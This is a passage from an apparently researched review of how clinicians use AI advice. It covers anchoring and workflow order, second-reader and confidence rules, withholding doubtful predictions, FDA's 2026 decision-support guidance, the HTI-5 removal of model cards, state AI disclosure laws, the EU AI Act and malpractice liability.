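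The claim also has to be one that would often be false if the AI's answer were wrong. Fever is easy to confirm, but it occurs in influenza, sepsis and drug reactions, so confirming it does little to distinguish between them. A more useful explanation would give the findings that separate the leading diagnoses, including any that count against the AI's choice. Xu and colleagues recommend a similar approach, giving clinicians brief reasons in routine cases and showing them comparable cases or conflicting features when they disagree with the AI.

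For the mole, the tool could outline the border it considers irregular and show the ten most similar past cases, whatever their diagnosis. For the woman with rosacea, it could show the guideline passage and the patient facts the recommendation depends on, marking pregnancy as unknown if the record doesn't mention it. Each display gives the clinician something specific to look at. These designs are reasonable but unproven, because none of the three studies tested them in this form.

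Clinicians need enough time and knowledge to check an explanation. Reading 190 words of reasoning, about the average length in the radiology study, takes most of a minute, and looking up the facts takes longer. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert may not have the time or specialist knowledge to check a paragraph, but she can check one abnormal result. Regulators also expect clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation, which is another reason to keep explanations short and specific.

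A vendor can test its explanations before selling them by giving one group of clinicians the AI's answers alone and another group the same answers with explanations. The test needs enough wrong answers to measure how often each group accepts them. Asking the second group which explanations they found convincing would also give s and t. For explanations written by an LLM, a quicker test is to have the model defend an answer known to be wrong and mix the result with explanations of right answers. If experienced clinicians can't pick out the explanation of the wrong answer after checking them all against the case, the explanations shouldn't appear beside the advice as evidence that it is right.

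## Should the clinician decide first, and should the AI sometimes stay silent?

A hospital can choose when a clinician sees the AI's answer, and can hide it in some cases. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether a breathless patient has pneumonia, and an AI can assess the same X-ray and test results. The table shows four ways to organise the work.

| Workflow | First step | Second step | Final decision |
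|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The doctor opens the case and sees the AI's answer with it | She examines the X-ray and results | She decides |
| Clinician first | She examines the case and enters her own answer | The software shows her the AI's answer | She keeps or revises her answer |
| Independent judgements | She and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer | The software compares the two | A fixed rule settles any disagreement |
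| Selective prediction | The software estimates whether the AI is reliable for this patient | It shows the AI's answer, or tells her that it is withholding it | She decides |

### How a first answer becomes an anchor

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. A doctor who first sees the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia may look for signs of it and stop when she finds some. Asking for her own diagnosis first should prevent this, but she may then anchor on that diagnosis and defend it against better advice. Having her decide first could therefore reduce over-reliance on the AI only by increasing under-reliance.

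In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings with an AI's help. Eleven saw the AI's output straight away, and eight saw it only after entering provisional answers. The software put a red triangle beside a finding when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold should look much alike, so a sudden jump in how often radiologists reported them suggests that they were anchoring on the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output straight away reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who entered provisional answers first reported 25% and 40%.

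The radiologists who answered first had the opposite problem, revising only 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%). On findings that experts usually agree about, the AI-first group did better when the AI was right (96% accuracy against 94%) and worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, at 91% and 90%.

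The order made little difference for findings that need immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of these when the AI flagged them first and 65% when the radiologists answered first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers chose to compare urgent and less urgent findings after seeing the results, and the groups were small. Still, radiologists plausibly look harder for conditions that could kill the animal.

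People sometimes change their first answer after seeing the AI's, even when the AI is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted images before seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). The AI can also influence people who keep their first answer. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

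### The AI as first or second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether 70 American physicians should see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. The trial used the same six written cases as the GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues, and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a partner. The AI analysed the case, compared its list of diagnoses with the physician's, and criticised each diagnosis. One group of 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using their usual references, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

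| Workflow | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Usual references only | 75% | – |
| AI as second opinion | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI as first opinion | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

Both groups clearly scored higher than clinicians using the usual references. The difference between the two groups was 3 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10. On the parts of the score that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). In the skin-image study by Xu and colleagues, final accuracy was about the same whether the clinician or the AI went first.

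Committing to an answer first did not fully protect physicians from bad advice either. After physicians in the second-opinion group saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The 75% baseline comes from this group's first answers, so the group's gain includes any improvement from looking at the case again.

These physicians revised their answers much more readily than the veterinary radiologists did. Even the 14 who asked the AI nothing after its first analysis all made changes. The different tasks may explain the difference, since a physician can improve a list of diagnoses by adding one, while a radiologist who has said a finding is absent has to reverse herself.

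The trial also found that the AI's answers were anchored to the physicians' answers. Physicians in the second-opinion group pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the instructions told the model to disregard them in its analysis. Everett and colleagues sampled 29 cases from each group. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, in 48% of the second-opinion cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases. A second opinion influenced by the first is less likely to catch its mistakes, which may have worsened the second-opinion group's performance. A developer could prevent this anchoring by sending the model only the case, storing its answer, and adding the physician's answer afterwards.

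### Two separate judgements and a rule

Clinicians who see AI advice rarely get its full benefit. The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. One response is to stop asking people to judge the advice.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a rule they call the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI each answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

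The researchers applied the rule to ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Two datasets were about skin cancer, two were about colonoscopy, and the others were about online reviews, faked videos, news headlines and predictions of rearrest. The rule was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.3).

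The gain came from how each method settled disagreements. When the AI was right and the person was wrong, people who saw the AI's advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while the second person in the tree sided with the AI 71% of the time. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who saw the advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Since the AI was right in 77% of all cases, the tree gained more by accepting correct answers from the AI than it lost by accepting wrong ones.

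If clinicians have accuracy h, the AI has accuracy a, and all their errors are independent, the rule's accuracy is

ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

The terms stand for the cases where the first clinician and the AI are both right, where only the clinician is right, and where only the AI is right. If h is 70% and a is 80%, these are 56, 14 and 24 of every 100 patients, respectively. The next table compares ways of settling the 38 cases where the two disagree.

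| Who settles the disagreements | Right in the end |
|---|---|
| The first clinician, after seeing the AI's advice (rates from the ten datasets) | 75 |
| A second clinician who is right 70% of the time | 83 |
| A second clinician with the rates from the ten datasets | 80 |
| Nobody: the hospital always follows the AI | 80 |

With the real rates, the second clinician gains about four patients over ordinary advice but none over the AI alone. The second and third rows differ because people and AI tend to find the same cases hard, so a second clinician is less reliable in the cases that reach her. If following the AI every time does as well as the rule, accuracy alone doesn't justify involving a person. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why a person should then take part at all, ethical and legal reasons aside.

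The comparison with ordinary advice also gives the rule an unfair advantage, because the rule uses a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. A fairer test would let clinicians who see AI advice consult a colleague equally often. Nobody in these datasets worked under the rule, since the researchers paired judgements that people had already made. In a hospital, a second doctor would know that every case she received was disputed, and if someone told her which answer was the AI's, her judgement would no longer be independent.

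### When the more confident party decides

A simpler rule needs only the two answers the hospital already has. When the clinician and the AI disagree, the hospital follows whichever is more confident. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question about the same 400 patients. Each is right 90% of the time for half of the patients and 60% of the time for the other half, and states that percentage as the confidence in each answer. The clinician's harder half and the AI's harder half overlap only by chance.

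| Patients | Clinician's accuracy | AI's accuracy | Right if the AI states its true accuracy | Right if the AI always states 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 100 | 90% | 60% | 90 | 60 |
| 100 | 60% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 400 | 75% | 75% | 330 | 300 |

When both parties state their confidence accurately, the rule gets 330 patients right, 30 more than either party alone. If the AI states 95% confidence every time, the rule always follows the AI and the gain disappears, even though the AI's answers are the same. The 30 correct answers lost are all for patients about whom the clinician had good reason to be confident. An equally overconfident clinician would cause the same loss, because the rule would always follow the clinician. If the overconfident party were also the less accurate one, the rule would do worse than the better party alone.

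This is a realistic danger with an LLM, since GPT-6 Sol gave high confidence figures for nearly all its MetaMedQA answers. A hospital can recalibrate confidence figures that are too high if they still vary with accuracy, but not if the figure is always 95%. The hospital should also test the rule on cases where the clinician and the AI disagree, because in the trivia experiment by Gor and colleagues, the AI's confidence didn't help settle disagreements.

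### Hiding advice that is likely to mislead

Selective prediction leaves the decision with the clinician but withholds some of the AI's answers. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) made an early proposal for its use in medicine in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*. Forty clinicians read 200 knee scans, with and without an AI that detects a torn ligament. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across the 8,000 readings with the AI, it led clinicians to correct 833 wrong diagnoses and abandon 132 right ones. Clinicians were especially likely to be misled when the AI's output was far from both 0 and 1, although the screen showed low confidence in these cases and the researchers had warned against relying on those outputs. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

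Wang and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the AI had withheld its answer for the 16 scans in this middle range. Misled diagnoses would have fallen from 132 to 77, and corrected ones only from 833 to 806. They used the same readings to choose the range and estimate its benefit, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. They also assumed that clinicians who know the AI has withheld its answer would decide as they do without any AI.

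Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. They asked 259 hospital clinicians to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw the AI's predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease in every case. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead. The table shows the results for the conditions on which the AI was usually wrong.

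| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI's prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Condition absent, but clinician diagnosed it | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Condition present, but clinician missed it | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but clinicians made different mistakes than they did without AI. For every 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it, they missed seven more diagnoses and made six fewer false ones. That is worse overall if a missed heart failure does more harm than an unnecessary drug. The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments, about 35% in relative terms, was statistically significant.

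A hospital that already shows every prediction should compare the last two columns instead. Withholding some predictions halved the false diagnoses and left the number of missed diagnoses about the same. This comparison is also more reliable than the one with unaided clinicians, because the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to these two groups, whereas every clinician did the cases without AI first.

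Clinicians may have missed more because they took a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was unlikely. They had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this, but a screen that shows a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure still directs attention to pneumonia. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld a prediction, so they drew some information about the patient from the message that it was withheld.

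The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, but a tool in clinical use would have to make that choice without them. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, trained a second model to do this, using emergency-department records from two American hospitals. In their simulation, clinicians with the filtered predictions did better than clinicians alone when the main model was more accurate than the clinicians. But the simulated clinicians accepted AI advice only when it predicted a worse outcome than they expected. The mammogram readers in the Nottingham study did not behave like this, since they missed more cancers when the AI had found nothing. The simulation also assumed that clinicians don't react when a prediction is withheld, an assumption that Jabbour and colleagues found reason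 to doubt.

### Reference images

A designer can ask clinicians to help check the AI's advice, rather than have the AI withhold advice that is doubtful. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, showed 69 physicians an AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray beside four X-rays with the same diagnosis, confirmed by physicians. The participants had to judge whether the new X-ray resembled those four.

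| Shown with the X-ray | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnosis and reference images | 69% | 27% |
| AI's diagnosis and a heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| AI's diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% |

The reference images may have helped physicians accept right answers, although the five-point improvement over showing the diagnosis alone could easily be due to chance. The images made no visible difference when the AI was wrong, but physicians did poorly on those X-rays even without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. All four images also illustrated the AI's diagnosis, which is the same weakness as showing only past melanomas beside a mole. Showing two images of each leading diagnosis would be a better test of the idea.

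### Choosing a workflow for each decision

A sepsis alert has to appear before the clinician makes a judgment, because it is meant to draw attention to a patient nobody may be assessing. Asking a nurse to enter her own estimate before she sees the alert would delay antibiotics when delay is most dangerous. Showing the AI's output first is also reasonable when the AI has been much more accurate in local tests than the clinicians who use it, since they would make more mistakes by ignoring it than by following it.

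Asking the clinician to decide first suits unhurried decisions in which she has expertise, such as reading a scan for a planned operation. It also leaves a record of what she thought before seeing the AI's answer. The evidence that it improves accuracy is weak, so the hospital has to consider how much time it takes. Fogliato and colleagues found no extra time, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per X-ray, but they cite experiments in which people who had to wait for or request an AI's advice took longer and relied on it less. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the second-opinion group took 92 seconds longer per case once the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions, which would add about half an hour to a clinic of 20 patients.

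There were six such physicians, all in the second-opinion group, and some had pasted in the case without their own answers. They were paid volunteers with a facilitator on hand, so busy clinicians would probably skip the step more often or type something like "infection?" to get past it. A token answer doesn't protect against anchoring on the AI. Asking for one leading diagnosis or one probability instead of a full list would at least make an honest answer nearly as quick as a token one.

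Independent judgements suit screening programmes, where clinicians answer the same yes-or-no question about thousands of people and can often wait for a second reader. Berger and colleagues found that having a strong performer break ties raised accuracy by 6 to 17 points over ordinary AI advice, depending on the first person's skill, while having a weak one do so lowered it by 1 to 3 points. The rule is impractical for a doctor working alone at night. It also fits open-ended diagnosis poorly, because two lists of five diseases will rarely match, so the software would need a definition of agreement.

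Selective prediction is most useful when the hospital knows in advance where a tool is unreliable and can say so on the screen. A sepsis score is a good one to withhold in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. Clinicians could mistake a blank space for a low score, but with a message such as "Risk unknown: no blood count yet", they would know why the score is missing and which test to order.

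## What do regulators and courts expect of clinicians and hospitals?

A message such as "Risk unknown: no blood count yet" can also matter legally, because American device law is more lenient with software when clinicians can see the basis for its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the companies that make medical software, other federal rules cover record systems and hospitals, and the states license clinicians and hear most malpractice claims. None of these rules sets a level of accuracy above which a clinician may simply follow the AI.

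### When decision-support software is a medical device

In 2016, Congress changed the legal definition of a medical device to leave out some decision-support software. The software has to meet four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets in detail:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
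2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results, guidelines or published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives her recommendations.
4. It lets her independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that its maker does not intend her to rely mainly on them.

Software that fails even one criterion is a device, and its maker may need FDA clearance or approval to sell it. FDA does not tell clinicians whether to accept a particular alert.

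Tools that look alike to their users may differ on the first criterion. A program that lists diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can stay outside device regulation, but one that ranks diagnoses from a photograph of a mole is a device, however good its explanations are. Frequent measurements count as a pattern. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a monitor's continuous readings are a pattern, as are the hourly heart rates and oxygen levels that some software checks for signs that a patient is getting worse.

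For the fourth criterion, which concerns reliance, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the software, on which data and with what results. The output for each patient should also flag missing or unexpected values. One of FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its labelling describes its purpose, users and outputs. FDA still considers the program a device because the clinician can't tell which parts of the record it used, how separate the training and test data were, or which variables mattered most.

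An LLM-based diagnosis tool could follow these recommendations without helping clinicians catch its errors. The physicians in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues could read every passage the tool cited, yet a citation often led them to give up a right answer. The legal test covers what a clinician can review, which is easier to establish than whether her review catches errors. FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion. Such a test would be more informative if it included wrong recommendations and counted how many of them the clinicians rejected.

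### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance explains how FDA interprets the law, but it is not binding. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the 2022 version with that of 6 January. The table shows the main differences and includes the correction.

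| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives one recommendation | A device | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Score for the risk of a specific disease | A device | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for some longer-term scores, but a score for the next 24 hours is a device |
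| Urgent decisions | Discussed under the third criterion | Software fails the fourth criterion, and FDA's examples also mention the third |
| Automation bias | Discussed under the third criterion | Discussed under the fourth criterion |

The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), takes the first change to mean that software with a single recommendation may not be a device at all. The text supports Gonzalez and Newberger's narrower reading, which is that such software still fails the third criterion but FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules against it, a policy called *enforcement discretion*. A developer can sell the tool under either reading, but under the narrower one FDA can withdraw its discretion without any change in the law.

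One of FDA's examples covers a diagnosis tool that names a single disease when the alternatives are "highly improbable". An analysis in the National Law Review points out that FDA does not say how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. LLMs can assign high confidence to wrong answers, so a developer shouldn't use the model's own confidence to decide when the other diagnoses are improbable.

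FDA's examples of risk scores under enforcement discretion include one for future heart problems, calculated from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, and one for death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. If the heart score predicted events in the next 24 hours, it would be a device. Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA does not say where the cutoff lies between these time frames. Hospitals commonly use scores for readmission within 30 days, which fall between the two. FDA lists software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as a device because it supports urgent decisions.

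Sepsis alerts are devices under FDA's guidance, which lists software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a clinician. A hospital that uses one can therefore ask the vendor whether FDA has authorised it and, if so, which version.

Law firms disagreed about why software for urgent decisions counts as a device. The 6 January version of the guidance removed all but one mention of time-critical decisions from its discussion of the third criterion. The National Law Review analysis suggested that the remaining mention might be an oversight, while Cooley concluded that FDA was now considering urgency under both the third and fourth criteria. The reissued guidance partly settles the question. Its history note says that FDA deleted a reference to time-critical decisions to match the 6 January update. Its text on the fourth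 criterion says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails that criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice.

But the examples in the reissued guidance still describe such software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4", so the wording remains inconsistent. This makes no practical difference to whether a sepsis alert is a device, because software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as one. Enforcement discretion would not help the alert's maker either, because FDA offers it only to software that otherwise meets the criteria.

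FDA defines automation bias to include both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. Its guidance states that the bias increases in urgent situations. Cooley objects that FDA's only citation for its concern is a 2004 article from an aerospace institute, and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. That article is weak evidence, but newer studies support the general concern, including the mammography studies by Dratsch and colleagues and the Nottingham team. The claim about urgency has less support, because these studies did not compare urgent decisions with unhurried ones, and the veterinary radiologists seemed less anchored on the AI's answer when a finding needed immediate care.

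Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the changes as helpful clarifications, not a fundamental shift towards deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger worry that FDA may have put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if they aren't properly validated. We think Covington's description fits tools for urgent decisions, which still count as devices, but the worry is justified for longer-term risk scores, because developers can now sell some of them without FDA checking their calibration.

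### The information vendors had to give hospitals

Until now, a second federal rule has helped hospitals check the predictive tools in their record systems. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the rule, HTI-1, in December 2023 and used it to add transparency requirements to the certification programme for health record software. According to HHS (2023), certified software supported care by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

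Since January 2025, developers of certified software with a predictive tool have had to make 31 "source attributes", together often called a model card, available to its users. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these cover, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it had performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks.

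The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the programme, is removing these duties through a new rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026. The removal takes effect on 28 December. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed 14. It kept the decision support criterion but, as the National Law Review explains, removed the source attributes, users' right to see and modify them, and the duty to manage risks. Developers may still publish model cards voluntarily.

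ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. HHS expects the whole of HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. ONC argues in the text of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that developers will have more time for what providers need and that more competition will give providers more choice.

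According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters on the model cards opposed removing them. Some argued that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who buy tools and oversee their safety, not for bedside clinicians. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospital and clinician commenters also objected to having to vet AI tools themselves without standard disclosures.

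We find the objections stronger than the reasons. A nurse responding to a sepsis alert has no time to read about training data, so we are not surprised that few clinicians opened the cards. But a hospital committee can compare a vendor's figures with its own. Researchers at the University of Michigan made this comparison for Epic's first sepsis model and found that it ranked patients less well than Epic had reported. Without a figure from the vendor, a hospital with a poor result would not know whether the tool was doing worse there than elsewhere.

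ONC's reliance on FDA is only partly convincing. The table compares the model card with what FDA recommends for software intended to meet the fourth criterion.

| Information | On the HTI-1 model card | In FDA's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and patients | Yes | Yes |
| Data used to develop the tool | Yes | Yes |
| Results of validation | Yes | Yes |
| Who paid for the tool | Yes | No |
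| Plan for maintenance and monitoring | Yes | No |
| Missing or unexpected values for this patient | No | Yes |

A vendor that says its product is not a device should therefore already have much of the information on the model card, and a hospital can ask to see it. But FDA's recommendations are not binding, and they leave out monitoring, which hospitals need because calibration changes over time. FDA also does not normally review software outside the device definition before sale.

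Hospitals can still require the information in their contracts, but they will have to do so for every tool, and small hospitals have less power to insist than large ones. Commenters also warned that vendors might sell the removed features back to hospitals as extras. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports ONC's reply that customers probably already pay for these functions and that separate charges would make the price clearer. ONC also assumes that developers will invest their savings instead of lowering prices, so hospitals should not expect a discount to pay for the extra checking. ONC may address AI oversight again in its next rule, HTI-6.

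Nonalgorithmic contrasts HTI-5 with a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the share to 84%, so the reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The government kept records of these decisions, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, obtained them through a lawsuit. These are insurance decisions, and a request that the AI did not approve may have been waiting for a person to look at it. But a hospital could calculate the same kind of figure for its own alerts, even if no regulator asks for it.

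### Discrimination, disclosure and medical boards

HHS adopted the non-discrimination rule that ONC pointed to (45 CFR § 92.210) in 2024. It forbids healthcare providers that receive federal funds from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability when they use *patient care decision support tools*, a term that covers paper scoring charts as well as AI. Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

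Using such an input is not in itself discrimination. Epic's sepsis model uses age, and older patients develop sepsis more often. But in the Tufts study, older patients without sepsis were far more likely than younger patients without it to set off an alert. A hospital that found a gap this large would have good reason to check whether older patients were getting antibiotics they didn't need.

A hospital that looks for tools by their inputs can also miss some that are biased. A model that never uses race can underestimate risk in one racial group if, for example, doctors have ordered fewer tests for those patients. The general ban still applies to the use of such a tool, but the hospital would find the error only by drawing a separate calibration curve for each racial group. After HTI-5, hospitals may also find it harder to learn which inputs a vendor's tool uses.

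State laws deal more directly with what clinicians do. In Texas, Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis if they act within their licence and review AI-created records to the state medical board's standard. They must also tell patients that they use AI. A second Texas law, House Bill 149, has required providers since January 2026 to disclose AI use in a patient's care, normally no later than the day treatment begins. California's narrower Assembly Bill 3030 has required clinics since 2025 to label messages about a patient's health written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them.

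Under 2024 guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American physicians, physicians are responsible for how they respond to AI advice. A physician who follows the advice should be able to give a reason, because accepting a recommendation without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If she departs from the advice, she should document why. State boards can choose whether to adopt the guidance.

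We think the principle is sound but that treating the two cases differently is risky. If physicians have to write a note only when they disagree with the AI, following it becomes the easier choice, which may encourage over-reliance. The requirement would also produce many notes, and because most sepsis alerts are false, most of those notes would document correct decisions to disagree. Asking for a brief reason in either case, but only when the decision has serious consequences, would avoid both problems.

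### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has stricter rules for AI systems it classifies as *high-risk*. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent body has to assess the device before sale. European device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. AI systems can also be high-risk if their use is listed in Annex III of the Act.

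The two routes now have different deadlines, which a 2026 amendment postponed.

| System | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring and other uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Annex III also lists systems that triage emergency patients. A hospital buying one should ask the vendor which deadline it is working to, rather than assume that all medical AI has until August 2028.

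The EU AI Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, such as a hospital that uses it. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. A patient may discover a missed cancer years later, so a hospital that wants to be able to explain its decisions would have to keep the logs much longer.

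Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness may not help much, since wrong advice lowered the scores of even the trained physicians studied by Qazi and colleagues.

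Hospitals have duties of their own under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The requirements for authority and support may be the most useful part of the article. Junior doctors who must phone a consultant before overriding a score have less authority than they appear to have on screen, and a nurse with 30 patients may not have time to exercise the authority she has.

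Some protections in the EU AI Act apply only to the uses listed in Annex III. For those uses, deployers must tell people when an AI system makes or helps make decisions about them, and people may ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. A bank's customer can therefore have a clearer right to an explanation under the Act than a patient whose doctor used a diagnosis tool, although other laws on medical consent and data protection may give the patient some of the same protection.

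### Why following and overriding can both be blamed

In a malpractice case, the patient usually must show that the clinician fell below the *standard of care* and that this caused harm. The standard is what a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would have done in the same circumstances. Courts establish it largely through expert witnesses and guidelines. The AI's output is one of those circumstances, so it doesn't set the standard or excuse the clinician from meeting it.

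| What happened | The patient's argument | The clinician's defence |
|---|---|---|
| She followed wrong advice | The record contradicted the advice, and a competent doctor would have noticed | The advice fitted the facts she had, and the tool had done well in local tests |
| She overrode right advice | The warning was on the screen | Most such warnings are false, and her examination pointed to another cause |
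| She did not use an available tool | A competent doctor would have used it | Competent doctors still work without it |

The last argument is weak while few clinicians use a tool, but it will get stronger if the tool becomes a normal part of care.

In principle, this standard resembles Fok and Weld's strategy-graded definition, because it judges a decision by what the clinician could have known at the time. But patients sue only after something has gone wrong, so a court may see the one correct alert that a doctor overrode and none of the many that the doctor was right to override.

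The standard also favours ordinary treatment. Suppose an AI recommends an unusually high dose. If the doctor gives the usual dose and the patient dies, then even if the AI was right, she can say that most of her colleagues would have done the same. If she gives the high dose and it harms the patient, she loses that defence. A doctor who worries mainly about lawsuits might therefore follow the AI only when it agrees with normal practice, and the patient would lose the benefit of its advice when normal practice is wrong.

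Causation can be just as hard to prove. The invented Dr Ames made 13 errors when the AI was wrong, but only three resulted from its advice. A patient claiming that the tool misled her doctor would have to show that her case was one of those three. The doctor's answer before seeing the AI's advice would help settle this, but only if it was recorded.

A hospital may be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, for example if it installed a tool without testing it or ignored signs that the tool had got worse. The vendor may face a claim that its product was defective. Contracts often shift the cost of these claims between hospital and vendor, so a hospital that negotiates for validation data after HTI-5 should also check who pays if the data are wrong.

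American courts have published very few decisions about harm from AI advice. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, and a case about a tool a hospital bought this year could take several years to reach an appeals court, whose rulings guide later cases. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older cases about software, devices and ignored alarms.

### What mock jurors decide

Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how jurors might respond to the arguments about blame. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) presented more than 1,300 American adults with lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, he had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who was then treated late and died (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). One version of each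 case did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate.

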